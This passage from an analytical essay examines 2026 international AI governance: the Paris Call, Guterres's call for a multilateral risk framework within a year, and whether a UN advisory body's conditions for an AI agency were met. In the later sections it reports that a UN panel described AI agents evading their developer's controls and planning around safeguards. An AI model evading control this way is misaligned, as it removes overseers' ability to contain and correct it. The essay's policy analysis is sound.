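On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not sign. In September, leaders of more than 20 countries had wanted binding measures. The invitation lists may have differed, so the smaller number of countries does not show that support had collapsed, but the Paris text was weaker.

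Two weeks later, on 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

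Participants in Barbados combined this with the older demand for access. They called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in poorer countries, and for shared regional pools of the chips used to run AI. This combination is closer than anything OpenAI or Guterres proposed in 2023 to the IAEA's arrangement, in which countries get help in exchange for accepting safeguards, although nobody made access to the chips conditional on accepting inspections.

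The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI had to be held accountable. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", but again did not specify an institution. In July he had made an argument that fits aviation better, telling delegates in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

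His deadline is very short by the advisory body's estimates. In 2023 its members thought that setting standards would take 12 to 24 months and verification more than 36. A framework ready by November 2027 could therefore contain some agreed tests, but probably not a working system of inspection. Guterres will also have left office by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical because he is leaving at an important moment for AI governance.

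### What the return of demand can show

"Retreat" can mean that people stopped asking for strong international oversight or that governments did not provide it. People were asking again in 2026, so Trump's presidency and rivalry with China had not been enough to suppress the demand. Either could still be enough to prevent an agreement. None of the moves between July and November opened negotiations on an inspectorate, and the American government's position had hardly changed since September 2025.

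The same reasoning applies to some of the other explanations. The UN was still short of money in 2026, and developers could still publish software that anyone can copy. Neither problem stopped people from asking for verification, although both would make it harder to deliver. The loss of champions looks more like a symptom than a cause. Guterres set a deadline only after the incidents, and Amodei also wrote after them, in an essay of 12 September that asked companies to slow down and give independent evaluators full access.

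The evidence of danger did change. In June 2023 Stewart objected that nobody had established a credible path from AI to catastrophe. Three years later, a UN panel described agents that had evaded their developer's controls. Agreed evidence was lacking before the deferral, and demand returned when the evidence became stronger. Leicht's expectation that agreements would be narrow and follow a shock also fits so far, since the main results were an incident channel and a voluntary declaration.

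This is one episode, however, and several things happened at once. AI systems had become more capable, and the heads of leading companies were now asking for restraint. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The executives who called for restraint did so after the incidents, but they may have had other reasons, and their warnings probably persuaded some governments that a technical brief would not have. Demand can also return for a different reason from the one that made it fade.

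The United States also responded. In September, Trump brought together a group of executives, and they signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Governments therefore responded to the shock differently, as we would expect if evidence of danger affects whether they act and their interests affect what they are prepared to do.

### Have the advisory body's conditions been met?

The advisory body named three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, the deployment of untraceable systems, and signs of superintelligence. This list is an independent check on the events of 2026 because the body made it two years earlier.

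The condition about control is the most likely to have been met. It requires only the prospect of a system that people cannot control or contain, and the UN Scientific Panel found no assurance in the incident that people could reliably control agents as they became more capable. One could object that OpenAI had neglected basic security, so a more careful company might have contained the same agents. That is a fair objection to calling those agents uncontrollable, but a weaker reason to dismiss the prospect of uncontrollable systems, especially since the panel thinks existing safeguards may not work on agents that can plan around them.

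The known incidents do not meet the condition about untraceable systems, because investigators and officials connected the agents in the Hugging Face and Australian cases to OpenAI. Someone could modify a downloadable model and release it anonymously, but the advisory body described actual deployment.

Signs of superintelligence, which the members never defined, are harder to judge. The UN Scientific Panel reported that the size of the software tasks agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. If that rate held for the two years after September 2024, the tasks grew between 11 and 64 times larger. An advocate could reasonably call growth this large a sign, but a sceptic could answer that it measures software work and not general superiority to people.

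One of the three conditions has therefore probably been met, and another has not. Whether the third has been met depends on a definition that nobody has agreed on. The advisory body did not require all three, and it did not promise that meeting one would lead to negotiations. Governments can next discuss the question together at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and in the review of the Global Digital Compact that September, two months before the deadline Guterres set.
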